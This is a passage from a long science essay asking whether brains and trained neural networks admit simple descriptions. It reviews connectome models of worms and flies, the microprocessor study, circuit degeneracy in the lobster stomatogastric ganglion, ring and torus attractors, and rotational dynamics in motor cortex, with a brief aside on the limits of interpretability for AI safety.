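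One objection is that areas of cortex differ. *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) measured the activity of 104 genes in 10.3 million mouse brain cells. Most cortical areas shared the same nine broad types of excitatory neuron, and a typical finer type appeared in six to twelve of the 37 areas. But the proportions of the finer types differed enough between areas to strongly predict which area a sample came from.

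Chen and colleagues also removed both eyes from newborn mice, and the mix of cell types in the visual areas shifted towards the mix in neighbouring areas. Some of the difference between areas therefore depends on sensory input, but genes probably contribute too. The review *Cortical Cartography* describes studies of human tissue in which gene activity differed between many areas during development. Most areas became more alike with age, which is hard to explain if experience creates all the differences.

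Byrnes accepts that areas vary, but compares the variation to running one algorithm with different settings and training signals. This view fits the shared cell types well, but it is hard to refute because almost any difference could count as a setting. Gene activity shows which parts an area contains, but two areas with the same parts could still compute differently.

### Innate structure

Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory emphasises what animals have from birth, including human circuits that are ready to learn language. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker go further and argue for innate, specialised modules. Byrnes replies that discussions of innateness tend to treat the whole brain as one unit, although behaviour present at birth could come from the brainstem. Some researchers think that regions below the cortex control most of a newborn's movements. A readiness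 to learn language is also compatible with learning from scratch, because an architecture can favour certain patterns without containing them. For example, convolutional networks, which are often used for images, start with random weights, but their structure favours patterns among neighbouring pixels.

A reader of the post objected more specifically that some neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular angle even in animals that have never seen anything. Byrnes asked whether this would still happen without retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across the retina before the eyes open and might act as training data. The reader answered that blocking the waves substantially disrupts the visual cortex. This supports Byrnes's view, since it suggests that even structure present before sight depends partly on activity, but it does not show that the connections start out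 random.

The case for random starting connections is stronger in the cerebellum. An adult human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. Byrnes doubts that the genome could specify the inputs to each one. Fruit flies have a similar arrangement, and their connections differ even between genetically identical animals. If a granule cell's inputs are random, later neurons must learn what to do with its output. The same reader doubted that this argument extends to the cortex, where connections between layers follow regular patterns.

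Even if the learning rules are simple, the full recipe for a brain may not be. The Steering Subsystem needs specific instructions for vomiting, shivering, hunger, fear of heights and much else. According to the magazine Asterisk, a 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes's theory predicts this, but the finding also means that the complicated part of the recipe is in the part that trains the rest of the brain.

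Byrnes replies that someone building a general AI could leave most of this out. A drive for curiosity and one for attending to human language might be enough, perhaps with a few signals to help set up the learning system. That may be right for building AI, but it leaves out much of what is needed to understand people, because the omitted circuits include the social instincts, which by Byrnes's own account shape what people come to want.

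### What theory can say about training

The learning rules of artificial networks are known because people wrote them. Researchers can also record every weight at every step of training, but the process is hard to understand because so many weights affect one another at once. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that a mathematical theory of what the learning rules do is starting to emerge.

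In some simplified networks, theorists can solve for the whole course of training. Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight, w₁, and then by another, w₂. It should learn to multiply by s. If the weights start out equal and change in very small steps, their product u = w₁w₂ follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Learning is slow at first because u is small, then fast, then slow again as u approaches s. Starting from u = 0.01, the network gets halfway to its target by time 0.75 if s = 4, but only by time 2.3 if s = 1. Under certain assumptions, the training of larger networks without nonlinear functions splits into independent equations much like this one, so these networks learn the strongest relationships in their data first. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, although no equally general solution exists for them.

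Another result concerns the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½λx², where λ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x shrinks. With λ = 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5 and overshoots by more than the last. x shrinks only if λ is below 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers trained several kinds of network on small photographs, using the whole dataset for every step, the largest curvature rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Theorists can now explain fairly well why it stops rising, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

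Theory also helps engineers choose training settings. With a suitable scaling of the weights and learning rates, the best learning rate for a narrow transformer is nearly the best for a much wider one, so engineers can search for it on a small model, which takes less compute.

Other regularities are still mostly empirical. Within a family of architectures, the loss on new data follows a power law in computation, so each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by about the same fraction. If one tenfold increase takes the loss from 4.0 to 3.6, the next should take it to about 3.24. Researchers can measure this fraction and extrapolate, but no theory reliably predicts it from the data and the architecture.

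Theorists can get exact answers about very wide networks under one way of scaling them, in which each weight hardly moves during training. They can then accurately predict the network's error on new data. But the hidden activations hardly change either, so the network learns no new features, which are what people most want to understand about a trained network. Under another scaling, the network does learn features, but the mathematics is much harder.

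### From the rule to a particular network

Even in the two-weight network, the learning rule and the task can determine what function the network computes without determining its weights. If s = 4 and the weights start equal and positive, they both end at 2. But training with very small steps never changes the difference w₁² − w₂², so if that difference starts at 15, positive weights end at 4 and 1. Both networks multiply by 4.

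Someone who also knows the starting weights can calculate the answer. For a large network, this means running the training again, which reproduces the network without explaining it. Simon and colleagues think that building a theory that tracks individual weights in practical systems is almost hopeless, and they aim to predict aggregate quantities instead.

The starting weights may matter less than this example suggests. Networks trained from different random starts, and sometimes with different architectures or data, often represent inputs in similar ways. If this similarity is general, a theory might predict some of what a network will contain before anyone looks inside. However, how similar the networks appear depends heavily on the measure used, and researchers have not agreed on one.

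The rule is most useful for predicting the effects of changes to the training setup, such as a larger model or a different learning rate, and much less useful for predicting the effect of switching off a particular neuron in a trained network. The rule also doesn't specify whether a network that adds three numbers starts with a + b or with b + c, since either order gives the right answer. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning without interpretability. They compare the theory to physics and interpretability to biology, and hope the theory will explain why particular mechanisms develop, much as evolution explains why organisms have the parts they do.

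Byrnes is more doubtful about how far interpretability can go. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he says he added a passage about it in January 2026 because several people had told him that interpretability would be enough to make a brain-like AI safe. He allows that researchers, given enough time, might understand any single item such a system has learned. But some items may be hard to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a salesperson persuasive. There would also be millions of items to examine, and they would keep changing because the system would keep learning as it ran. A company that kept pausing its system to check them could lose out to a less careful competitor.

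If a network's weights stay fixed after training, researchers can study it for as long as they like without it changing. They would still have millions of items to examine, and a simple learning rule does little to reduce that number.

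## Does knowing every part make a system understandable?

Neuroscientists have never had the complete access to a large brain that researchers have to an artificial network, and many expect that better data would bring understanding. We can test this expectation on a few smaller systems where people have mapped all or most of the parts, including an old computer chip, the neurons that drive a lobster's stomach, and the nervous systems of a worm and a fruit fly. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

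### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

The MOS 6502 processor ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. The Visual6502 team stripped the casing off some of these chips, photographed them under a microscope and traced how their 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on this map is accurate enough to run classic video games. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used the standard methods of neuroscience to study the simulated chip as if it were an animal with three behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

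Jonas and Kording already knew what a good explanation of the processor looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the numbers held in two small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit that does the adding consists of one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Students of electrical engineering learn this hierarchy, so Jonas and Kording could ask whether any of the methods would lead someone to it.

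They began with ablation, which means disabling a part to see what changes. They jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors, while 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. The transistors perform simple operations such as addition, and a game fails if it needs the broken one. Calling some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would therefore be misleading, and the labels would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

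Neuroscientists also plot tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate varies with some property of the stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike, and plotted the spikes against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The paper shows five of them, and none directly helps set pixel brightness. Their tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

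The wiring diagram alone did not explain much either. An algorithm that groups parts by their connections sorted the transistors around three registers into several types, including some that store information in time with the chip's clock and some that mostly invert a signal. These patterns are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do little to explain how it executes an instruction. Another method checked whether past activity in one region helps predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

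The last analysis concerned dimensionality, the number of independent variables needed to account for the activity of many units. Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six time-varying components and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some components closely matched the chip's two-phase clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Such matches would look like a discovery in a brain, but someone could learn that these signals exist in the chip and still have no idea that it follows instructions.

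The methods failed partly because starting up a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. The ablations would have been easier to interpret if the processor had repeated a single operation. The methods also had no way to identify levels of organisation. They returned lists and groupings of transistors, without indicating that several transistors make a gate or that several gates make an adder.

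A chip is an odd substitute for a brain, though. A small team designed it, it has no noise, and it is brittle. 44% of its transistors are individually essential to all three games, whereas brains can often compensate for damage. Jonas and Kording accept that one should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains. But most of the differences ought to make the chip easier to study, and they see little reason to expect the same methods to do better on a brain. They also agree that better experiments exist. They think neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches then in use.

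The study is good evidence that these methods can return plausible results without explaining how a system works. The methods missed the chip's excellent simple description, so the study is no evidence that brains lack one.

### Many circuits for one rhythm

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of 26 to 30 neurons, depending on the species, that moves the stomach of crabs and lobsters. According to *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits*, the ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, which has a period of about a second, and a slower rhythm with a period of 5 to 15 seconds.

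The wiring of even a few of these neurons is hard to work out from recordings. In the early 1980s Eve Marder and Judith Eisen recorded from three types of neuron in the pyloric circuit and realised "to our horror" that nine different wiring diagrams fitted the recordings (Marder 2015, *Understanding Brains*). They found the right one by using light to inactivate neurons one at a time and in pairs. A neuron called LP had seemed to inhibit the pacemaker neuron AB directly, but it turned out to inhibit PD neurons, which are electrically coupled to AB.

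The right diagram doesn't give the strengths of the connections or the properties of the cells. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set these. Their model has one pacemaker cell, which combines AB and PD, and two follower cells, LP and PY. The pacemaker fires a burst that inhibits the followers, which then fire as they recover, LP before PY.

The model has seven synapses, and each could take five or six strengths between 0 and 100 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance), which gives 135,000 combinations. Each cell also came in five or six versions, giving 150 combinations of cells and 20,250,000 circuits in total. Prinz and colleagues simulated all of them. The cells burst in the right order in 4,047,375 circuits, or 20%. For a stricter test, they took the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, from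 recordings of 99 lobsters. The rhythm still fell within the range on every feature in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%.

These circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. This synapse is also weak in real animals, so the search did identify one detail that matters.

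Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, meaning that different underlying parts produce nearly the same result. Conversely, circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms if their cells differed, so even a complete wiring diagram that included the strength of every synapse would not be enough to predict the rhythm.

Degeneracy also makes it risky to average over animals. In the two-weight network that multiplies by 4, one animal might have weights of 4 and 1 and another 1 and 4. Averaging them gives weights of 2.5 and 2.5, which match neither animal and multiply by 6.25 instead of 4.

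The model is a simplification, and real ganglia must also work under the influence of many neuromodulators, which could rule out some of the 452,516 circuits. But in a lecture abstract in *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2018), Marder reports that many of the parameters that matter for the rhythm differ two- to sixfold between real animals. Such differences can stay hidden until conditions become extreme. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* describes how extreme temperatures make the rhythm "crash" differently in different animals. A description fitted to normal behaviour may therefore fail under an intervention, even if it was accurate for every animal beforehand.

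More recent models show similar freedom in their parameters. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a set of model circuits had very similar rhythms although seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* started from 100 degenerate models and found that the rhythm tolerates changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' intrinsic properties. A connectome records the synapses but not those intrinsic properties.

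The simple description of this ganglion is at the level of the circuit: a pacemaker inhibits two followers, which recover in order. This description applies from one lobster to the next, whereas a list of one lobster's conductances does not.

### The worm's wiring and its signals

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons in hermaphrodites and 385 in males. It was the first animal to have its connectome, the map of connections between its neurons, completed, nearly 40 years ago. The map has helped researchers identify circuits that link sensation to movement, but *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans* concludes that it cannot predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

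Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how well the wiring predicts one neuron's effect on another. They bred worms whose neurons fire in response to light and glow more brightly when active. They stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the others. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, passed a strict test for a reliable response, though many of the others were too uncertain to classify.

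Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other, and the chance fell with the number of steps between them. Yet a large fraction of directly connected pairs reliably showed no response. Randi and colleagues also built a simulation from the synapse counts, with the sign of each connection (excitatory or inhibitory) estimated from gene activity. Its predictions of response size had an R² below 0, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair. They then optimized the strength and sign of every existing connection, without adding new ones. The fit improved but was still poor, which suggests that the connectome is missing more than connection strengths.

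It lacks some chemical signals. Neurons can release neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. A neuron called RID has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, and the simulation predicted that it would have no effect on the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. In the experiment, all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides in the usual way, the responses shrank or disappeared. A search found 53 other pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only by such signals.

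*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this second network, based on which neurons make each peptide and which have a receptor for it. The network is dense and decentralised, with a large core of highly interconnected neurons. This makes it harder to study the worm one module at a time, because a group of neurons that looks isolated in the wiring may be receiving signals from many others.

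The experiment has limits. The worms were immobilised, and the engineered strain crawls at less than a fifth of the normal speed even when free. The simulation's assumptions about timing may also be wrong. But the connected pairs that stayed silent and the responses to RID do not depend on the simulation.

The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. They list what happens to each neuron when another one fires, which is useful for prediction but doesn't show what the neurons or their responses are for.

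### A fly brain with one free parameter

In 2024 researchers published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million chemical synapses (*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, 2026). Earlier whole-brain models included about 15% of the neurons, and their builders guessed many of the connections from the cells' positions. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), these earlier models had limited power to predict individual neurons' activity.

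Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, got surprisingly far with the fly's wiring alone, given what happened with the worm. They modelled 127,400 neurons as identical leaky integrate-and-fire units. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses, and its sign depends on which neurotransmitter the neuron is predicted to release. Most other values come from earlier measurements and models of flies. The one free parameter is the effect of a single synapse, set at 0.275 millivolts. The firing threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so at least 26 excitatory synapses must act almost together to make a resting neuron fire.

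The researchers first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, MN9 fired in every simulation. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100. At most 455 of the 127,400 neurons responded to sugar at the stimulation rates they tried. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* reports a similar pattern in a linear model of the fly brain. Activity in that model is best described by small groups of neurons that have little effect on one another, although short paths connect almost any two neurons. Nobody has yet done enough stimulation experiments in real flies to test this.

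Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted no effect for the other 95 and was wrong about four. The model was therefore 95% accurate, but always predicting "no effect" would have been 87% accurate because only 14 types had any effect. Its success on 10 of the 11 types it expected to cause extension is more impressive. Across all 164 predictions the researchers could test, the model was right 91% of the time, or 84% excluding this experiment.

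Some of the correct predictions were new. Researchers had thought that a poorly understood class of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, attracts flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited feeding, though not enough to block the response to strong sugar. Experiments on flies confirmed both points. The model also made correct predictions about a separate circuit, which makes the fly groom its antennae when touch-sensitive neurons at their base are activated. Two groups of these neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses, but the model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly. Recordings confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons block the second group's effect.

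The model's mistakes also show the limits of its simplifications. In the model, no neuron fires unless something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore missed the role of a cell called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed the role of Usnea, which appears to depend on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues expect poor results for any circuit with a lot of background inhibition or signalling outside synapses, and they cite the worm experiments as an example. Feeding and grooming may be unusually easy to model because signals travel along short paths from a known sense to a known movement.

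### Adding a task to the wiring

Motion vision is harder because the circuit has to compare current input with input from a moment earlier, which depends on how fast each cell reacts. A connectome does not record reaction times, so Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, looked for values that would let the circuit detect motion.

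Their model covers 64 types of cell in the fly's optic lobe, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. Because the optic lobe repeats the same columns of cells across the eye, they could give all neurons of a type the same properties. This left 734 free parameters: two for each cell type, and a synaptic strength for each pair of connected types. They trained the model by backpropagation to estimate how each part of a video is moving. A second, smaller network produced the estimate from the fly network's activity, but it received that activity only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself.

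The training used no recordings from flies. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models from different starting values and compared the ten best with results from 26 published studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types where the answer was known. They also predicted that T4 and T5 cells detect moving edges, as experiments had found.

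The researchers removed ingredients one at a time to learn what each contributed. With random parameters and no training, the models still predicted the preferences for light and dark correctly, so those mostly follow from the wiring and the signs of its connections. They did badly on direction of motion, which required training on the task. Models given only which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring between individual neurons, predicted activity poorly even after training. Merging all the excitatory types into one and all the inhibitory types into another made the predictions as bad as with random parameters, but merging the four subtypes of T4, and those of T5, did no harm. Such tests help in choosing an abstraction because they show which distinctions between cells the predictions depend on.

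The task did not determine which direction of motion T4c neurons preferred. In real flies, they respond to upward motion. The 50 models fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion or had no preference. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so models with the wrong preference performed almost as well as those with the right one. In the models where T4c preferred downward motion, two of its input neurons, Mi4 and Mi9, had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. A single measurement of T4c in a fly is enough to identify the correct group, which also has the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

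The simulation has 45,669 neurons, too many for anyone to keep in mind, but it led to a simple explanation of how T4 neurons respond to the direction of motion. A T4 neuron receives fast excitation from one place in the visual field and delayed inhibition from a place beside it. An edge moving in the preferred direction reaches the excitatory side first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving the other way triggers the inhibition first, so excitation and inhibition arrive together and largely cancel. This mechanism in the model matches recordings.

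The approach may work less well elsewhere. In a simulated test with networks that recognise handwritten digits, the researchers used only the knowledge of which neurons connect and estimated the rest by training. The correlation between predicted and true activity was 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. When they also used rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

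### What a connectome has to be combined with

The successful fly models began with some knowledge of function. Shiu and colleagues knew which neurons detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis, and Lappalainen and colleagues knew that the circuit detects motion. The analyses of the microprocessor used no such knowledge. Jonas and Kording think it would have helped a lot, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one. Even labels on the inputs can make wiring easier to understand. *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) traces the neurons that sense touch on the fly's head. The circuit is organized by position on the head, which makes sense once one knows that a fly grooms the spot that was touched.

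Cell types also help by reducing the number of things to explain. In the fly's visual system, researchers had divided neurons called Dm3 into two subtypes, and the connectome revealed a third. Seung predicted from the wiring of all three that they detect the orientation of edges as part of a circuit for seeing shapes (*Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, 2024). Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings later confirmed the prediction. They list many other hypotheses from fly connectomes that survived testing, but still describe the wiring as "necessary but rarely sufficient".

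Learning a task is weaker evidence of what a network's wiring is for when the network has more trainable numbers. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* describes a network with the fly's connections and one trainable number per connection, which learned to add two-digit numbers. Flies presumably have no circuit for such addition. With that many trainable numbers, learning a task shows only that the wiring permits it.

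Dynamics are the hardest ingredient to supply because researchers have measured so few of them. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, shows how much a model's results can depend on guesses about the rest. Modellers often compare a circuit's real wiring with shuffled wiring to argue that the wiring matters. But they may first have tuned the cells' unmeasured properties until the real wiring worked, which puts the shuffled version at a disadvantage. Liu demonstrated this by testing a mirror image of the connectome in Lappalainen and colleagues' model. The mirrored version can do the task nearly as well as the original when its parameters are tuned for it, but with the original's parameters it did worse than a shuffled connectome in all 50 models. Shiu and colleagues' shuffled brain models might likewise have done better if their synaptic strength had been tuned separately. According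 to Liu's summary, *FlyHack* (2026), another test of the visual model, found that conclusions about the model's mechanism depend on which trained version is studied and which intervention is used.

Some claims held however Liu tuned the models. Separate dopamine signals for reward and punishment improved learning, and the fly's sense of heading needed its ring-like wiring. A claim about the mushroom body, where flies learn to associate odours with reward or punishment, depended on the tuning. The real output wiring of its main cells scored 0.09 higher in memory accuracy than a shuffled version, even when Liu tuned each version separately. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with other data, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower. The result depended on what share of the active cells belong to one subtype. Imaging suggests about 44%, and at that value the model with the real wiring could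 not learn at all. Real flies do learn, so the model must be missing something, and comparing it with shuffled wiring could not have revealed that.

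## Does brain activity reduce to a few variables or modules?

Neuroscientists can also look for simplicity in what neurons do rather than how they connect. A recording of a thousand neurons gives a thousand numbers at every moment, but if the neurons' activity rises and falls together, a few variables may be enough to reproduce them all. The neurons may also divide into modules that researchers can study one at a time. Researchers have found impressive examples of both, mostly in circuits with a narrow function, but activity elsewhere fits either description much less well.

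### Counting dimensions

The activity of N neurons at one moment is a point in a space with N axes, one for each neuron. Over time, the points form a cloud. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. If the variances along these principal axes are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the participation ratio is

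PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, so this activity is close to one-dimensional. Ten equal variances give exactly 10, whatever their size.

The participation ratio can be too low or too high for the purpose. With variances of 9 and 1, the smaller axis adds only 0.2 to the ratio, but it might encode the animal's decision. The ratio can be too high when activity follows a curve, because it counts straight axes. For example, a ring of 16 neurons might have one neuron for each of 16 headings, with exactly one firing at a time. The variance is equal along 15 axes (the sixteenth has none, because total activity never changes), so the ratio is 15, even though the heading alone determines every neuron's activity.

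### A ring for heading

Fruit flies have something close to this imaginary ring. Their E-PG neurons each cover one wedge of the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain. In *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, Seelig and Jayaraman held each fly by the head as it walked on a ball in a virtual-reality arena, and imaged the neurons' calcium levels, which rise with activity. A single bump of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned. The bump followed visible landmarks, and in darkness it followed the fly's own movements.

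Decades earlier, theorists had proposed a circuit that would behave like this, called a ring attractor. Neighbouring neurons excite each other, which keeps the bump going, while long-range inhibition prevents a second bump. The model summarises the whole population with one angle. It predicts a single bump that persists without input and moves by sliding to neighbouring positions.

Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested these predictions by imposing a false heading on the ring. They bred flies whose E-PG neurons respond to laser light and aimed the laser at one part of the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one faded away. After they switched the laser off, the new bump settled to a natural size, then either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly to nearby positions. In a simpler "winner-take-all" circuit,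 where each neuron just suppresses the others, the bump should instead sometimes vanish and reappear far away.

Kim and colleagues also tested which kind of ring circuit best fits the data. If the interactions between neurons varied smoothly around the whole circle, making the bump jump 180° should take more laser power than making it jump 90°. They found no significant difference, which favours a circuit with excitation only between nearby neurons and equal inhibition everywhere.

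These experiments come close to an ideal test of an abstraction, because the researchers changed the brain's counterpart of the heading variable and the circuit then responded as the simple model predicted. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman calls the fly's ring "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor".

The tests tell us more about how the fly's brain holds a heading than about how the fly uses it, because replacing the bump had little effect on the behaviour of the tethered flies. The bump also stopped following the fly's turns during tethered flight in darkness. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because tethering removes the usual feedback from the halteres, small organs that sense rotation. Describing the bump as the fly's heading is therefore accurate only in some conditions.

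The same description can fit circuits with different wiring. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020) modelled the head direction circuits of fruit flies and locusts in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, and both worked as ring attractors. The fly circuit's pattern of inhibition let it respond faster to turns, while extra connections made the locust circuit more tolerant of noise. Mammals also have heading neurons whose activity seems to travel around a ring, but according to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, researchers have not yet been able to measure how these neurons connect.

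### A torus for position

Two variables describe an animal's position on a floor. Rats and mice have neurons called grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Grid cells form groups called modules. Within a module, the cells' patterns have the same spacing but are shifted relative to each other.

Because the patterns repeat, the same combination of cells becomes active again when a rat walks far enough in one direction, much as a video game character who leaves the screen on the right reappears on the left. The same thing happens in a second direction, so the module's possible activity patterns form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Attractor models of grid cells predict that a module's activity will stay on a torus in any surroundings, because the connections between the cells keep it there.

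In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) tested whether the joint activity of grid cells forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells. They reduced each module's activity to six principal axes and searched the resulting cloud of points for holes. To do this, they drew a ball around each point and gradually enlarged all the balls together, so that accidental gaps soon filled in while real holes lasted. A torus has one connected piece, two loops (one around the doughnut and one around its tube) and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed these features, which lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

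The researchers then moved the rats to a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel. The hexagonal patterns became distorted, but the torus remained. Each cell's preferred position on the torus differed by about 31.5° on average between the two environments, compared with 135.8° when the cells were shuffled. The torus also appeared during sleep, when the rats were not moving around. It was present in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module showed no torus in either kind of sleep, perhaps because the researchers had recorded too few of its cells.

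*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports that grid cell activity formed a torus in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed. The mice could move only forwards or backwards, so their movements do not explain why the activity covered a two-dimensional surface.

The evidence for the torus is less direct than for the ring. Gardner and colleagues changed the rats' surroundings and state, but did not push the activity off the torus to see whether it came back. Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that oscillations in neural activity play a key role in making the torus appear, so the connections between grid cells may be only part of the explanation. A single torus also can't fully specify the rat's location, because its pattern repeats across the floor. The brain needs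 several modules with different spacings to tell one place from another.

### Rotations during reaching

In motor cortex, neuroscientists had long disagreed about which features of a movement the neurons represent. A neuron's favourite reach can change between the preparation for a movement and the movement itself, so a label such as "prefers leftward reaches" soon fails. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), proposed that preparation sets the network's starting state, and a fixed rule then carries the state forward. For a rotation, the rule is

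dx/dt = −ωy and dy/dt = ωx,

where x and y are the strengths of two patterns of activity across the population and ω is the speed of rotation. The point (x, y) moves in a circle. Its starting position determines the size of the circle and where on it the movement begins, but has no effect on the speed.

Churchland and colleagues analysed 469 neurons from four monkeys, along with 364 simultaneous recordings from electrode arrays in two of them. Each dataset covered 27 to 108 kinds of reach. In the most suitable plane, the activity rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, including reaches in opposite directions. The rotations lasted only about 1 to 1.5 cycles.

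The model predicts that neural activity rotates at the same speed during fast and slow reaches. In one monkey, the speed was 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones. In another, it was 12.2 and 13.5. Fast reaches had larger rotations rather than faster ones. Simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity did not rotate consistently, which counted against the older view that motor cortex simply represents features of the movement.

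However, the rotations leave out much of the variance. The best plane accounted for 28% on average, and the two or three planes with rotations at different speeds together accounted for 50–70%.

Rotations can also appear without a rotating circuit. If two neurons produce the same wave a quarter of a cycle apart, plotting their activity against each other makes a loop, even if neither neuron affects the other. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) produced rotations from simulated velocity-tuned neurons by giving them different delays. They then reassigned each neuron's responses to different reaches while preserving the overall relationships between neurons. This test distinguished their simulation from a dynamical system, which explained the recordings better.

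Even so, the rotation need not originate in motor cortex. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports similar rotations in arm movements and in part of the somatosensory cortex, which receives sensations from the body. A system that continually corrects the arm using feedback could also produce these rotations. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (Suresh, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) reports no such dynamics when monkeys grasped objects. Rotation therefore looks like a useful description of reaching, but not of how motor cortex works in general.

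### Neurons that respond to combinations

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is important for memory and planning, have mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to several aspects of a task at once. Polysemantic neurons in language models raise a similar problem. In one experiment, each of two monkeys saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other. Depending on the task, the monkey then had to recognise the sequence or recall it by looking at the objects in order. Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks make 24 conditions.

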